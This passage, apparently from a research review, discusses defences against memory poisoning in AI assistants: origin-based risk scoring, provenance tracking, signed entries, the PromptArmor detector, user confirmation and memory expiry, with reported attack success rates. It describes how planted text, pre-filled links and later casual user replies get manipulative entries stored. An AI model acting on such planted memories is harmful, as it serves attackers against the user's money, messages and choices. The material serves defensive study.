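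$$\text{usefulness}=0.6\,u+0.4\,r,\qquad \text{risk}=t\,(1-o)$$

Here *u* is future usefulness, *r* is reliability, *t* is the type of information (1 for an instruction, 0 for a fact) and *o* is the trustworthiness of its origin. The system stores the candidate if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted sender, with an origin score of 0.2, has a risk of 0.8, so the system rejects it. The same instruction from a client, with an origin score of 0.5, has a risk of 0.5, so the system can store it.

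An instruction from the user has an origin score of 1 and therefore no risk. This is a serious gap for the buttons Microsoft found, because a label would attribute the company's words to the user. The software that opens the link could fix this by marking the text as pre-filled.

The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks the first for signs of manipulation. Under this policy, assistants using three of the models stored 15% of the planted memories on average, but those using the small Llama 3.1 8B stored 77%. Adding a check on each memory at retrieval brought the attack's overall success rate below 12% with the three models and to 20% with Llama. The assistants' performance in a simulated work week hardly changed. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

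A label also must be kept when the system summarises or combines memories, as ChatGPT's background process does. *MemLineage* (2026) proposes recording which earlier entries each memory came from. The agent could still recall a memory derived from an untrusted entry, but it could not take a sensitive action because of it. This would protect a bank transfer better than a restaurant recommendation, which few systems would class as sensitive.

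Signing each memory entry cryptographically offers limited protection. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves which component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true. A hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory would produce valid signatures for false entries.

Judging entries by their text alone works mainly against commands. Dash and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to detect prompt injection. It caught 84% of planted texts with obvious signs, such as commands, but only about 43% of those that resembled ordinary information. In a test by Torres and colleagues, PromptArmor caught 85% of texts containing orders but only 6% of those containing polite requests or false statements.

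### Confirmation and expiry

An assistant could ask the user before storing anything. The question would have to show the exact entry and its source, because a casual "yes" is weak evidence of consent. One type of attack that Dash and colleagues tested used a later, ordinary affirmative reply from the user as permission to save the planted text. OpenClaw stored this type most often, in 68% of cases.

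Frequent confirmation requests would also annoy people, who might start approving them without reading, as O'Reilly warned about permissions for skills. The requests would be especially frequent if a background process constantly revised a summary. It would be more practical to request confirmation only for entries that favour a company or change how the agent handles money or messages. None of these studies tested confirmation as a defence.

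Memory expiry doesn't require the user's attention. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, the share of tasks in which the system followed the planted text fell over time in four of the five systems, but in Letta it stayed at about 15% after more than 30 tasks. Letta keeps some memories permanently in the model's context, so their use doesn't depend on outranking other memories in retrieval.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a trust score for each memory that declines with age. They found it hard to choose a threshold, because a strict one could block every entry while a loose one missed subtle attacks. In *Generative Agents*, repeated use keeps a memory fresh. Counting age from the memory's creation would prevent this, but copies the agent makes later would still have new dates. Some old memories, such as a food allergy, are also too important to lose. A product could let a preference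 for a company expire after a few weeks and keep the allergy until the user removes it.
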